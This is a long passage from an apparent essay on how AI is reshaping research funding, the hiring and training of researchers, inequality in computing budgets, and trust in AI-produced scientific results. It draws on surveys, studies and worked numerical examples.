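A draw among all ten would do even better in this example, gaining 5.5 months without any writing. But that works only because the worst idea is still worth something and nobody else can enter. A draw that took no work to enter would attract people with worthless ideas, and AI could write each of them as many entries as the rules allowed. A lottery therefore needs a threshold that poor proposals fail and a limit on entries per person. The Marie Curie scores are worrying because a threshold that 95% of proposals pass excludes few of them.

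Several funders have tried lotteries, and Huxiu's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026) describes the results. Since 2022, the Swiss National Science Foundation has used them to choose among proposals near the funding line that its reviewers can't rank against each other. It had reason to doubt reviewers' rankings, because a 2018 study found that 43 reviewers hardly agreed when they scored the same 25 NIH applications. At the British Academy, which draws lots among proposals that meet its standard, applications rose by about 70%, the share from Asian applicants rose from 13% to 19%, and the winners came from a wider range of universities. These changes make funding fairer, but the extra applications add to the work of reviewers, who still have to read everything before the draw.

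A German foundation for university teaching uses a lottery before peer review to decide who may submit a full application. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* examines this scheme, in which the estimated cost fell by about 68% and women's share of the grants rose from 38% to about 47%. A random draw can't favour women, so the change presumably came from who entered or from the later review. If the funder with 785 applicants reviewed only 250 of them, chosen by lottery, reviewing would take 375 person-days instead of 1,180, but the applicant with the best idea would have a 68% chance of being excluded before review.

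Critics object that a lottery ignores how well a project fits with existing methods and problems, which an expert can judge. Voters may also dislike having their taxes given out by chance. The first objection is weaker near the funding cutoff, where experts' rankings seem to be mostly noise.

### Judging the person, or letting AI judge

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to look beyond the proposal to the researcher, their team and their past work. In the contest model, this has the advantage that researchers who compete by doing good science produce something useful even when they lose. Gross and Bergstrom also list drawbacks: cumulative advantage for people who already have grants, new barriers for outsiders and Goodhart's law. A track record consists largely of papers and citations, and Brandt had only one paper when she applied for her first grant, so funders would have had little to judge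 her by. AI has also made papers, like proposals, easier to produce.

Interviews test something that is harder to delegate to AI, and UKRI will use them for its riskier awards. But they take a lot of panel time, so someone still has to draw up a shortlist first.

AI could screen grant applications, but an early attempt went badly. In September 2026 Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI system had rejected half the applications to a cybersecurity competition before any person read them. After a backlash the organiser, CRANE, agreed to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). DORA (2026) found that most funders forbid their own reviewers to put any part of an application into an AI system, mainly to protect confidential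 ideas.

UKRI is starting more carefully, with a trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with the panels' decisions. This can reveal gross errors, but an AI system that matched the panels perfectly would also have learned their mistakes. If applicants' AI systems are learning from past winners too, the applicants' and funders' systems could reinforce each other. A better test would check whether the proposals the AI system ranked highest led to better research, but most rejected projects are never carried out. Lotteries could help because they fund some proposals that a panel or an AI system would have ranked lower.

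### Paying to test ideas

All of these remedies are ways to choose better among written ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that science is no longer short of ideas. AI agents can propose hypotheses with little effort, but testing them still takes laboratories and time, so the paper argues that funders should spend more on shared experimental facilities and automated laboratories.

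One of its examples is Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates himself, and Google's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked and two of the system's did. Five drugs are far too few to show that the system has better judgement, and Peltz had to test them to find out which ones worked.

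Suppose agents give Brandt 50 explanations of why her bacterium stops working in cold soil. Each takes six weeks to test, and her growth chambers have room for three experiments at a time, so testing them all would take about two years. Another 50 explanations would only lengthen the queue, but with twice as many chambers she could test the original 50 in about a year.

Google DeepMind has an interest in this argument, because its agents are worth more to laboratories that can test what they suggest. The change may also be smaller than it sounds, because grants in laboratory science already pay largely for testing. Brandt's grant paid for an instrument and the work of two doctoral students. Automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields, and can't make cells or bacteria grow faster.

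Shared facilities would also have to turn people away, so researchers might compete for machine time with the same kind of polished proposals. But a facility could give many hypotheses a cheap first test and reserve the expensive experiments for those that passed. Brandt might get a week in one growth chamber for a one-page proposal, and the next six months only if the bacteria did what she had predicted.

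## Hiring and training researchers when output is cheap

Once Brandt has her growth chambers, she needs people to run them. Suppose forty students apply for a doctoral place in her laboratory, and thirty of them have published a paper. A few years earlier, a published paper would have put an applicant among the strongest candidates. Now that research can be automated, she can't tell whether an applicant spent a year or a weekend on a paper.

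### What a list of papers can still show

People who read a candidate's publication record usually want to know whether the candidate is able, works hard, understands the subject and will produce more. The record used to be enough to judge all four, because hardly anyone could write the papers without ability, effort and understanding, and someone who had done it once could probably do it again.

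AI most weakens papers as evidence of effort, since six papers might now represent three years of work or one month of using AI. It weakens them almost as much as evidence of understanding. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) quotes a young mathematician whose project stalled for several weeks because of a closely related paper written by AI. The mathematician couldn't understand the statement of its main theorem, and none of the paper's human authors could help much.

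A researcher's record is still some evidence of ability. If everyone in a field has the same tools and one person keeps getting better results, that person is probably choosing problems well or catching mistakes that others miss. The blogger siddevic suggests in *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026* that the number of regular papers may already have stopped indicating a candidate's quality, and that the number of good ones matters instead. But a hiring committee can't easily tell whether better results came from good judgement or a bigger computing budget. Records in laboratory science probably remain more reliable, because a chatbot can't do physical work such as keeping bacteria alive.

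A university that is hiring needs to know what a researcher would add to the AI tools, and a publication record is now poor evidence of that. The record may predict future output as well as it ever did, since someone who published twenty papers with AI last year will probably publish twenty more next year. But the university could buy those papers without hiring the author.

### A survey of 268 young mathematicians

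Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, of MIT's mathematics department, surveyed graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and neighbouring fields between 17 September and 8 October 2026. They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and about 85% of the responses came from graduate students. Of the respondents, 69.9% said the probability of their continuing in academic mathematics had gone down "over the last couple of months". According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post.

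The sample wasn't random. The researchers asked colleagues at other universities to forward the survey to their departments, and it also spread through word of mouth and conference group chats. People worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check, and warn that their own opinions might have influenced what they asked and which groups they contacted.

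The survey opened nine days after OpenAI announced its proof about fluid flow, when alarm was probably high. But almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems, so a later survey might have found even more pessimism.

The headline question measured only the direction of the change, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 80% to 79% counts the same as one whose chance fell from 80% to 10%. It also measured expectations, and nobody yet knows how many of these people will leave.

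The question also didn't mention AI, although almost all of the rest of the survey was about it. Young researchers have reasons to worry besides AI. In theoretical computer science, Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) describes hiring cuts and freezes at poorer universities, falling undergraduate enrolment, and American policies on visas and research funding. It still predicts that the strongest students will find good positions, and reports that quite a few departments are advertising several jobs.

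The written answers explain some of the anxiety. One respondent's main source of stress was not knowing how committees would judge candidates. Another avoided AI for fear of harming their own development, and thought students who used it now looked more employable because they had more publications. A third asked how future committees would know a person was smart if AI could replicate their papers, a problem that professors who proved themselves before AI don't have.

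### Three papers and a blackboard

*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a proposal from a group of theoretical computer science faculty. They want hiring committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test how thoroughly candidates understand those works, for example with a "chalk talk" at a blackboard.

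Limits on how many papers applicants can submit are already common in Europe. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts reports that the main German and Dutch funding agencies judge applicants by the few publications they attach. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. A three-paper limit should discourage hasty work, because a new paper helps an applicant only if it is better than their third-best one.

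The rule still rewards people for having many papers to choose from. Suppose that one paper in ten is excellent, whoever writes it. A candidate who has written six papers has less than a 2% chance of having three excellent ones to submit, while one who has used agents to produce thirty has a 59% chance. The committee sees three papers from each and might conclude that the second candidate is much more talented.

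This also favours candidates who can afford the best models. Fortnow asks whether departments will reward good prompting and access to expensive AI. Of the 181 people who told Brandenberger and colleagues how they paid for their AI subscriptions, 62% paid at least partly with their own money.

The July 2026 cut-off favours older candidates. Someone who had published eight papers by then can submit all eight plus three new ones, while someone who started later can submit only three, so the committee will know much less about the younger candidate. It's reasonable to trust the older papers more, but some of them were written with AI.

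A test of understanding is harder to game, because a candidate who can answer an expert's questions about a proof understands it, no matter who found it. But a chalk talk, like STOC's videos, may disadvantage people who are nervous or less fluent in English.

The bigger problem is time. If three professors questioned each of 200 applicants for an hour and a half, they would spend 900 hours in total. Questioning eight finalists would take only 36, so in practice the committee would have to choose the finalists based on their papers, statements and letters. Fortnow says many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated, and he expects candidates to word their AI disclosures carefully, or even misleadingly, once committees start judging candidates by them. An AI system could do the first round of interviews, though Fortnow suspects computer science departments would feel queasy about it.

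### Telling candidates what counts

Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, wants departments to say in their job advertisements, starting with the current hiring season, which activities they expect to remain valuable as AI improves. Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, used AI to solve a significant open problem in queueing theory, then spent three weeks with an adviser finding a proof that made the key idea clear. Partway through, Harlev began to worry that someone else would publish first. As long as jobs go to whoever solves the most problems first, researchers who spend weeks making a proof clear risk losing jobs to those who don't.

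If a department advertised that it valued clear explanation, those three weeks would improve a candidate's chances of being hired there. The advertisement would also help the survey respondent who didn't know what committees wanted. But one department can't do much for a candidate who is applying to fifty, and Harlev is relying on other departments to do the same until a consensus emerges.

Candidates will produce whatever kind of work a job advertisement asks for, such as lecture notes if it asks for exposition, or software, and AI can write both. This way of hiring might work best in its first year, because candidates wouldn't have had time to build a record to match the advertisement. The department would mostly find people who had done this work when nobody was rewarding it. After that, it would increasingly favour people whose advisers told them early what to produce.

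Gusev and Bernal Neira go further and say that nobody should use publication counts to judge researchers in hiring, promotion, grants or rankings. This would remove the reward for padding a record, but committees might replace the count with something worse, such as an adviser's fame or a warm letter. An unknown candidate with a solid list of papers would then lose some of their best evidence. When the first citation database made citations visible, scientists at lower-ranked departments were among those who gained most.

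Huiberts describes a sensible compromise in which the committee judges quality from the attached papers and uses the full publication list only to check that an applicant has enough experience to carry out their plans. Applicants who already have many papers then have no reason to publish more, and the committee can still see whether an applicant has ever finished a paper.

### How junior work makes senior researchers

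Hiring committees choose among people whom somebody else has already trained. Gusev and Bernal Neira worry that there will be fewer of them, for reasons that amount to the following argument:

1. Junior researchers start with small, well-defined parts of other people's projects.
2. Doing these tasks for years, under someone more experienced, is how they develop judgement.
3. Agents can now do many of the tasks more cheaply.
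4. A group with a fixed budget will therefore get more results by hiring fewer juniors and buying more computing.
5. Experienced researchers start out as juniors, so a field that does this will later run short of them.

One mathematician in the survey wrote their first paper because an older graduate student needed help with simple but tedious calculations. AI could probably do those calculations now, but the project also taught the mathematician a lot and gave them a mentor for the rest of their doctorate. Comparing a student's salary with the price of tokens would leave out both benefits.

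The delay makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose a field has 1,000 experienced researchers who each stay for 30 years, so about 33 leave every year and 33 newly trained people replace them. Training takes ten years. If the field halves its intake today, the number of experienced researchers will stay the same for ten years and then fall by about 17 a year. Even if the field restores the old intake as soon as the number starts to fall, the decline will continue for another ten years, until about 830 are left.

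No single laboratory has much reason to prevent this. Brandt pays to train her students, but most of them will do their best work somewhere else.

The argument depends most on its second step, the claim that doing the tasks forms judgement. Some of the drudgery surely taught people very little, and a student who directs agents through twenty small projects a year might see more ideas succeed and fail than one who works through a single project by hand. But a student who has never done the work may not recognise a failure when the agents report a success.

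### Evidence from students, inventors and young workers

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to an AI model did better on practice exercises than students without it, but did worse once they lost access. When the model gave hints instead of answers, students did neither worse nor better afterwards than those who had no AI.

This result supports the idea that people learn by doing the work themselves, and suggests that how much they learn also depends heavily on how they use AI. Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, advises beginners to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI. The experiment involved exercises, though, which are very different from ten years of research training, and it can't show whether a doctoral student would catch up later. The board game Go is a more hopeful precedent, because human players' moves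 became better and more original after programs surpassed them.

According to Gusev and Bernal Neira's summary of research by the economist Benjamin Jones, the age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by roughly eight months per decade in the late twentieth century. Inventors also became more specialised and worked in larger teams. Jones attributes these trends to the accumulation of knowledge, which means each generation has to learn more to reach the frontier. If AI agents take over the easier contributions, newcomers will have to learn still more before they can contribute. But AI might also shorten their training by explaining unfamiliar papers or supplying the specialist knowledge that inventors used to get from teammates. Jones's data predate these systems, so they can't show which effect is larger.

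The evidence on hiring comes from the wider economy. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

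Huxiu reports that in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' August 2026 update, a simpler version of this gap grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, mainly because firms hired fewer people. The researchers caution that the gap is descriptive and doesn't estimate AI's effect, so it doesn't show that 19% of young workers lost their jobs to AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI was widespread, and it is larger than in some national surveys.

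*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) didn't find an effect in national survey data. Unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026 was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it hadn't risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed didn't change the result.

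Both studies could be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a teacher is missing from the payroll figures for programmers but isn't unemployed. The payroll figures are more relevant to the training argument, since someone who takes up teaching isn't learning to be a senior programmer.

None of these studies directly measures how AI affects research careers. Doctoral places depend on grants, teaching needs and university budgets, and AI may affect these quite differently from a company's demand for junior programmers. The training argument is plausible but still a prediction, and direct proof would take about a decade.

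### Could cheap research create more research jobs?

Gusev and Bernal Neira also give the opposing case. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power was worth using for more things. Cheaper research could likewise make many more questions worth asking, and somebody would have to choose among them, check the answers and put them to use. Gusev and Bernal Neira present this as a possibility and concede that agents may do those jobs too.

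Whether research jobs increase depends on how much more research people want. Suppose AI cuts the human work needed for each result to a tenth. If people then want thirty times as many results, the work will require three times as many researchers. If they want only three times as many results, seven in ten researchers will be surplus.

The comparison with coal works best for companies, which can spend more on research when it makes them more money. A public funder with a fixed budget can't do that. It might get ten times as many results from the same staff, but it can't pay for more staff, and whatever it spends on computing has to come out of salaries. For researchers who depend on public money, the optimistic case therefore requires governments to increase research budgets just as each result becomes cheaper. That could happen if the results are valuable enough, but a finance ministry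 might prefer to keep the savings.

A boom in research wouldn't necessarily help beginners either. If the new jobs involve directing agents and judging their output, employers will want experienced people, and each laboratory will still have reason to let others train the beginners. Gusev and Bernal Neira want institutions to treat training as a shared long-term asset and fund it deliberately. For example, a funder could give Brandt money for a student and bar her from spending it on tokens.

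## Computing power, budgets and who gains from research tools

Without that restriction, Brandt would have to weigh each student's salary against the tokens it could buy. Her competitors face the same choice, but some of them can spend thousands of times as much on computing as she can. How much this hurts her depends on what the extra computing adds to their research.

People tend to make one of two opposed claims about AI and inequality in research:

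- *The access claim*: AI lets people do competent research who used to lack the money, colleagues, training or English for it, and it helps them more than it helps people who already had these things.
- *The concentration claim*: AI gives a growing share of the most important results to whoever can pay for the most computing or has the best models.

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, think cheap AI tools could give poorly funded researchers abilities that only elite laboratories used to have. They also think the centre of AI research has moved to private companies, which have far more data, computing power and engineers than universities do.

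Automated research tools can let more people take part in research even if the hardest results still go to those with the most resources. In astronomy, for example, cheap telescopes have let thousands of amateurs do useful work, but discoveries about the earliest galaxies go to people with time on a $10 billion space telescope.

### An early network and a games console

Evidence from earlier research tools mostly supports the access claim. BITNET, a computer network that began in 1981, let universities exchange email and files. The economists Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb (2008) compared when American universities joined BITNET with the papers their staff published in seven leading engineering journals. Universities collaborated more after they joined. Middle-ranked universities gained most, largely by writing more papers with top-ranked universities.

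Waverly Ding and colleagues (2010) followed 3,114 life scientists at 314 American institutions over 25 years. Scientists published more and found more new co-authors once their campus had BITNET. Women gained more than men, and scientists at less prestigious institutions gained more than those at elite ones.

Universities chose when to join BITNET, so those whose research was already growing may have joined sooner. The Kinect is a cleaner test because nobody planned it as a research tool. Microsoft released it in November 2010 as a $150 motion sensor for a games console, and hobbyists soon connected it to ordinary computers. Tracking a moving body in three dimensions used to require expensive equipment and specialist knowledge. Jeffrey Furman and Florenta Teodoridis (2020) found that the Kinect led researchers in computer science and electrical engineering to produce more and try topics further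 from their previous work. The effects were stronger for researchers who had never published on motion sensing.

Spending more on AI keeps producing more results, whereas a rich laboratory couldn't get much further ahead by spending more on tools such as BITNET or the Kinect. A university needed to join BITNET only once, and a laboratory with three Kinects had little use for thousands more.

### Why a bigger budget solves harder problems

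A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so someone with money can run it many times and keep whatever works. As with rival research groups, if each independent attempt has a chance *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose Brandt can afford 10 attempts and a company can afford 1,000.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Brandt, 10 attempts | Company, 1,000 attempts |
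|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

With a hundred times the budget, the company is only about one and a half times as likely to succeed on the easiest problem, but 63 times as likely on the hardest. The access claim is therefore most plausible for routine problems, and the concentration claim for difficult ones.

Suppose the price of an attempt falls tenfold. Brandt can now make 100 attempts, which raises her chance of solving the hardest problem from 1% to about 10%. The company can make 10,000, so it will almost certainly solve that problem. It can then move on to problems where each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success. On each of those, the company will again have a 63% chance and Brandt a 1% chance. Cheaper computing lets her do work that was out of reach, but it doesn't bring her any closer to the frontier of research.

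This calculation assumes that somebody can recognise a success. A computer can do this for a formal proof, but not for an explanation of Brandt's bacterium. The attempts may not be independent either, since a model that lacks a necessary idea could fail every time.

### Eighty-eight hours and ten thousand agents

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, is the clearest case of a large budget producing a major result. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's agents found the proof.

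On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Some groups tried to prove that a smooth fluid flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. OpenAI also gave its agents some easier problems, including a similar question about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours.

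OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the solution for fluids without viscosity. Later it collected the most useful ideas from each group and shared them among the groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Besides paying for repeated attempts, the budget let OpenAI try several problems at once and wait to see which looked most promising, which someone who can afford only one problem can't do.

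The agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In November, Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, published a simpler, self-contained proof. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) replaces an infinite series of corrections in OpenAI's construction with a finite procedure. It also cites Alpöge and Buckmaster's announcement of a breakdown with no outside force, which is closer to what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.

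OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion for Navier–Stokes. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. His calculation is rough because OpenAI used a stronger model with no public price, and it leaves out the text the agents read.

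Gusev and Bernal Neira's $800-a-month subscriptions would last nearly 680 years on $6.5 million. The computing probably cost OpenAI much less than it would have cost a customer. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside guess of about $1 million.

Even $800 a month is a lot for some researchers. That is $9,600 a year, more than the $8,600 the average Chinese professor earned in 2016. Chesterman and Loy add that many researchers lack reliable electricity or internet access, and that most AI systems work best in English.

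### How long until Brandt could afford it?

The price of AI is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess fell about 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated that the cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of about five- to tenfold a year.

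If the cost of the Navier–Stokes run fell at these rates, it would be:

| | Falling 13-fold a year | Falling 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $6.5 million | $6.5 million |
| After one year | $500,000 | $1.3 million |
| After two years | $38,000 | $260,000 |
| After three years | $3,000 | $52,000 |
| After four years | $230 | $10,400 |

At the faster rate, Brandt could pay for such a run out of an ordinary grant in two or three years. This estimate may be too optimistic, because a test with known answers differs from an open problem that needs thousands of agents to work together. The price of matching an old score is also a poor guide to the price of setting a new record. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced tests has required more expensive models.

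A researcher who needs an answer to a question about soil may find it a bargain to wait three years and pay a two-thousandth of the price. But if she wants credit for a discovery that companies are also pursuing, three years is far too late.

### A salary or more computing

Brandt could also use cheaper AI to replace people. The best direct comparison of AI and people comes from research on AI itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design experiments and learn from the results, using eight tasks in areas such as training language models and predicting people's preferences. Each run allowed up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a widely used AI chip.

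The model being tested only described the experiments. A separate AI coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the programs and ran them. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coder and the same limits, with at least two on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared the models with the best human attempt at each task, using a *compute multiplier*:

computing the expert needed ÷ computing the model needed

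The multiplier is the time an expert takes to reach a given score divided by the time the model takes to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, so a laboratory could buy 32 runs for the price of one expert attempt.

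These results don't justify firing the laboratory's experts. The tasks came with a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multiplier for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and the experts never had to work without a score. The experts also weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which few laboratories would forbid. The study therefore compared AI with experts who lacked much of the help AI could give them.

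The models also made a mistake that a good supervisor would notice. The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another model in the test, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 model submissions for novelty and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the result is stronger evidence that anyone rarely invents something in 40 hours of computing than that AI has a weakness.

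TasteVal gave everyone a problem to work on, so it can't show whether a model would have picked a good one. Anthropic came closer to testing this by asking models which of two research proposals people had preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Anthropic thinks future models could close the gap.

Using more agents doesn't necessarily produce better ideas. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents read a recent paper and proposed five inexpensive follow-up experiments. On average, a team's proposals were not measurably better than those of a single agent using the same model. *rTaste* also cites METR's risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies. METR saw no sign that any of these companies depended on agents to choose research directions or allocate money. The companies had the cheapest access to agents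 but apparently still paid people to make these decisions.

The best mix of people and computing depends on what limits the work. Suppose Brandt has $90,000, and each paper costs $300 to draft with agents and $1,500 for an expert to check. She can afford 50 checked papers, spending $15,000 on computing and $75,000 on people. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, she can afford 58, and people's share of her spending rises from 83% to 98%. Cheaper computing leads her to spend more on people because expert checking limits her output more than drafting does.

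This reverses if agents can do the checking. A group that works on formal proofs might reasonably spend nearly all of its budget on tokens, apart from a salary for someone to choose the theorems, but a group that studies soil bacteria would soon run out of growth chambers if it did the same.

Laboratories can also use extra computing power to let models think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, which raised the total cost by 53%. Its compute multiplier rose by 38%, although the confidence interval included no improvement. They estimate that this gain equals 1.4 months of progress in models. A laboratory that couldn't afford the extra thinking could therefore get roughly the same benefit by waiting six weeks for a better model.

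### When the best model isn't for sale

Waiting for a better model helps only if that model becomes available. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an unreleased model, still in training, that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Even Astra did not go on sale until two days after the run began. Nobody outside the company could have bought the same run that week at any price.

In the table of attempts, a better model raises *p*, the chance that each attempt succeeds, and a bigger budget raises *n*, the number of attempts. On a very hard problem, a model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt helps about as much as ten times the budget. If the public model has no chance of solving the problem, a bigger budget does not help.

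TasteVal gives a rough idea of how much early access to a model helps. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. If that trend holds, a company that can use a model six months before everyone else will run experiments about four times as efficiently as others, even without buying more chips. But the quality of models' final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 14.6 months, so the same head start would improve results by only about a third. The main advantage of early access is therefore speed, which the priority rule rewards heavily.

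The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) admired the result but called the model's inaccessibility "a major problem" for open science and equal opportunity. Keeping the model private also makes it harder to learn from OpenAI's failures. The company published the total number of tokens it used, including those for problems its agents didn't solve, but outsiders can't rerun the agents to find out how much the results depended on the model, the number of attempts or luck.

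Companies have taken over the part of AI research that needs the most computing, while universities still have a large role in the rest. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an author from industry rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, while universities remained the leading source of highly cited research.

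Other sciences may not follow AI closely, because their most expensive step is often an experiment. But they increasingly use AI as a research tool, so the companies that own the best models may gain an advantage in fields where they have never employed anyone. Gusev and Bernal Neira imagine a company running its agents on a hundred fields before each release. In some fields, the output could exceed a year's published research. The company would then choose which problems got attention and which results others could read.

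Even when only a few organisations can afford to produce a result, many others can still benefit from it, as long as the company that produced it publishes enough for them to use. Chesterman and Loy describe the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry as disorienting for universities, because it honoured work done inside a company, Google DeepMind. But half of the prize went to David Baker of the University of Washington. DeepMind had also made its predicted protein structures free, so a biologist with no computing budget could look one up in minutes. Lei and Ren simplified OpenAI's proof less than twelve weeks after it appeared.

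### Public computers and their limits

Gusev and Bernal Neira ask whether institutions should provide computing as a shared resource, like libraries. Governments have begun to do this, but on a small scale compared with the companies. In 2023 an American task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) that would cost $2.6 billion over six years, and a pilot started in January 2024.

The proposal averages $433 million a year, the same amount Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion. At that rate, it would spend the proposed six-year budget in under four weeks. Much of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers, so this comparison exaggerates the gap in research computing, but probably not by enough to make the gap small.

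Public computers look much larger compared with what an ordinary scientist needs. Britain's Isambard-AI opened in July 2025 with 5,448 chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. Running around the clock, all of them together could support more than 3,200 projects a day of the size used in TasteVal. Germany's JUPITER, which opened a few months later, has about 24,000 similar chips. Machines like these could make a big difference to thousands of laboratories, even if they couldn't match a leading AI company's capacity to train models.

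Researchers can use a public computer to run experiments, train their own models and run open-weight models, which anyone can download. But they can't run Claude or GPT-6 Astra on it, because the companies that make them don't share the model files. To give researchers the strongest models on sale, a government would have to pay the companies. It could buy subscriptions like Gusev and Bernal Neira's for about 45,000 researchers for $433 million a year. This would greatly widen access, but it would leave universities dependent on the companies' prices and rules, and it wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased models.

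A government could instead spend the money on a few very large projects. One run at the estimated price of the Navier–Stokes proof would cost as much as a year's subscriptions for about 680 people. Subscriptions seem better for routine research, where ten attempts are often enough, while large runs are better for problems that researchers have almost no chance of solving on a small budget. An agency that spent everything on subscriptions would leave those problems to the companies.

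The agency could allocate large runs the way a shared laboratory might allocate experiments, giving everyone a small allowance and more to people whose first attempts look promising. OpenAI did something similar when it moved its agents to Navier–Stokes after they had solved an easier problem.

Shared computing could also make it easier to compare researchers. Gusev and Bernal Neira worry that when two equally able people have unequal budgets, employers and funders will attribute the difference in their results to talent. The better-funded researcher could then win more money and get further ahead. Dividing each person's results by their spending would instead overrate almost anyone with a small budget. In the table, the company spends a hundred times as much as Brandt on the easiest problem for only one and a half times the chance of success. To compare how well two researchers use computing,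 a funder could give both the same allowance on a public machine for a month.

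## Epistemic authority: whose word counts as knowledge

A laboratory with a huge computing budget still needs other people to believe its results, and most of those people will never check them. A farmer who reads that Brandt's bacterium removes a pesticide from soil takes Brandt's word for it. She in turn trusts others, including the company that calibrated her instrument.

People who accept a claim on someone else's word usually assume that somebody has checked it. AI systems can now produce results that nobody has checked, and some that nobody can follow, so scientists have to decide when an AI system's output is enough reason to accept a claim.

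### Believing what you can't check

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that scientists can't avoid this kind of dependence. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, which measured the lifetimes of certain short-lived particles. No author had the time or the skills to do the whole experiment, and many wouldn't have known how their colleagues got a particular number. So either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Hardwig also thought it was often more rational to believe an expert than to think a question through yourself, because an amateur is more likely to get it wrong.

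That leaves the problem of which expert to believe. In 2001 another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree. All of them look different when one of the experts is an AI system:

- The experts' arguments. A novice can't judge the technical points but can notice who answers objections well. A language model answers fluently whether or not it is right.
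- Agreement from other experts. This counts for much less if they didn't reach their opinions independently, and different AI models tend to make the same mistakes.
- Credentials. A model has no degree, though its benchmark scores play a similar role.
- Interests and biases. A model has no career to protect, but the company that sells it has customers to keep.
- Track record. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse but can look at the sky on the day.

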